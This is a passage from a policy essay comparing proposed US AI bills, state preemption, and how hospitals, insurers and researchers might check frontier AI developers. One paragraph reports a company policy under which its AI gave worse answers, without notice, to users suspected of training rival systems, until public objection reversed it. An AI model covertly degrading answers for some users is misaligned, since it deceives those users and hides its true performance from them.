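| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Earlier proposals would have centralised control further. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, the first version of the FRONTIER Act sought uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups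 urged the Senate to set a strong minimum and let states add to it (ARI, 2026). Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

A federal minimum has the same advantages as the minimum in the hospital example, but one state's choices are more likely to affect other states. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so a large state with strict rules on training could in effect set the rules for every state. Hospitals in different states can more easily follow different rules on using AI. By Oates's reasoning, the case for letting states differ is therefore stronger for the use of AI than for frontier training.

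A regulator with the power to block models would also be a new centre of control. In the Anthropic case, a judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a company that criticised it, and a regulator could use its power to do the same. Combining the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators with the other bills' independent testers would provide some of the overlap that Ostrom found in long-lived commons.

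Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the speed of development. Its regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee AI research. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the compute used for frontier training keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would use about 11 times as much by then.

### What divided control cannot fix

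Dividing control over the use of AI leaves frontier training with the same few developers. Chalmers accepts this, but hopes that professional bodies, insurers and buyers will together force AI companies to satisfy "many masters". Whether they can depends on how much a company would lose by refusing. If hospitals bring in 2% of a developer's profits and meeting their conditions would cost 3% of profits, the developer would do better to stop serving them. Hospitals would have more influence if other customers wanted the same conditions, or if the hospitals could switch to another good model.

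Public criticism sometimes changes a company's policy where customers lack such power. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that allowed its AI to give worse answers, without notice, to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Many researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. The researchers could object only because they knew about it, and Anthropic still made the final decision.

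Hospitals and insurers also have no influence over a model that its developer never sells. A company could keep its strongest model for its own research, which would give its leaders the exclusive access that Forethought fears. The SAFE AI Act would cover this case by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally. Buterin's proposal to spread knowledge faster might narrow the leading companies' advantage, but competitors would still need chips.

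An American regulator would have no authority over training in China. Valencia's canals have a shared court, but no international body has similar authority over frontier AI developers. Creating one would require competing governments to agree on inspections.
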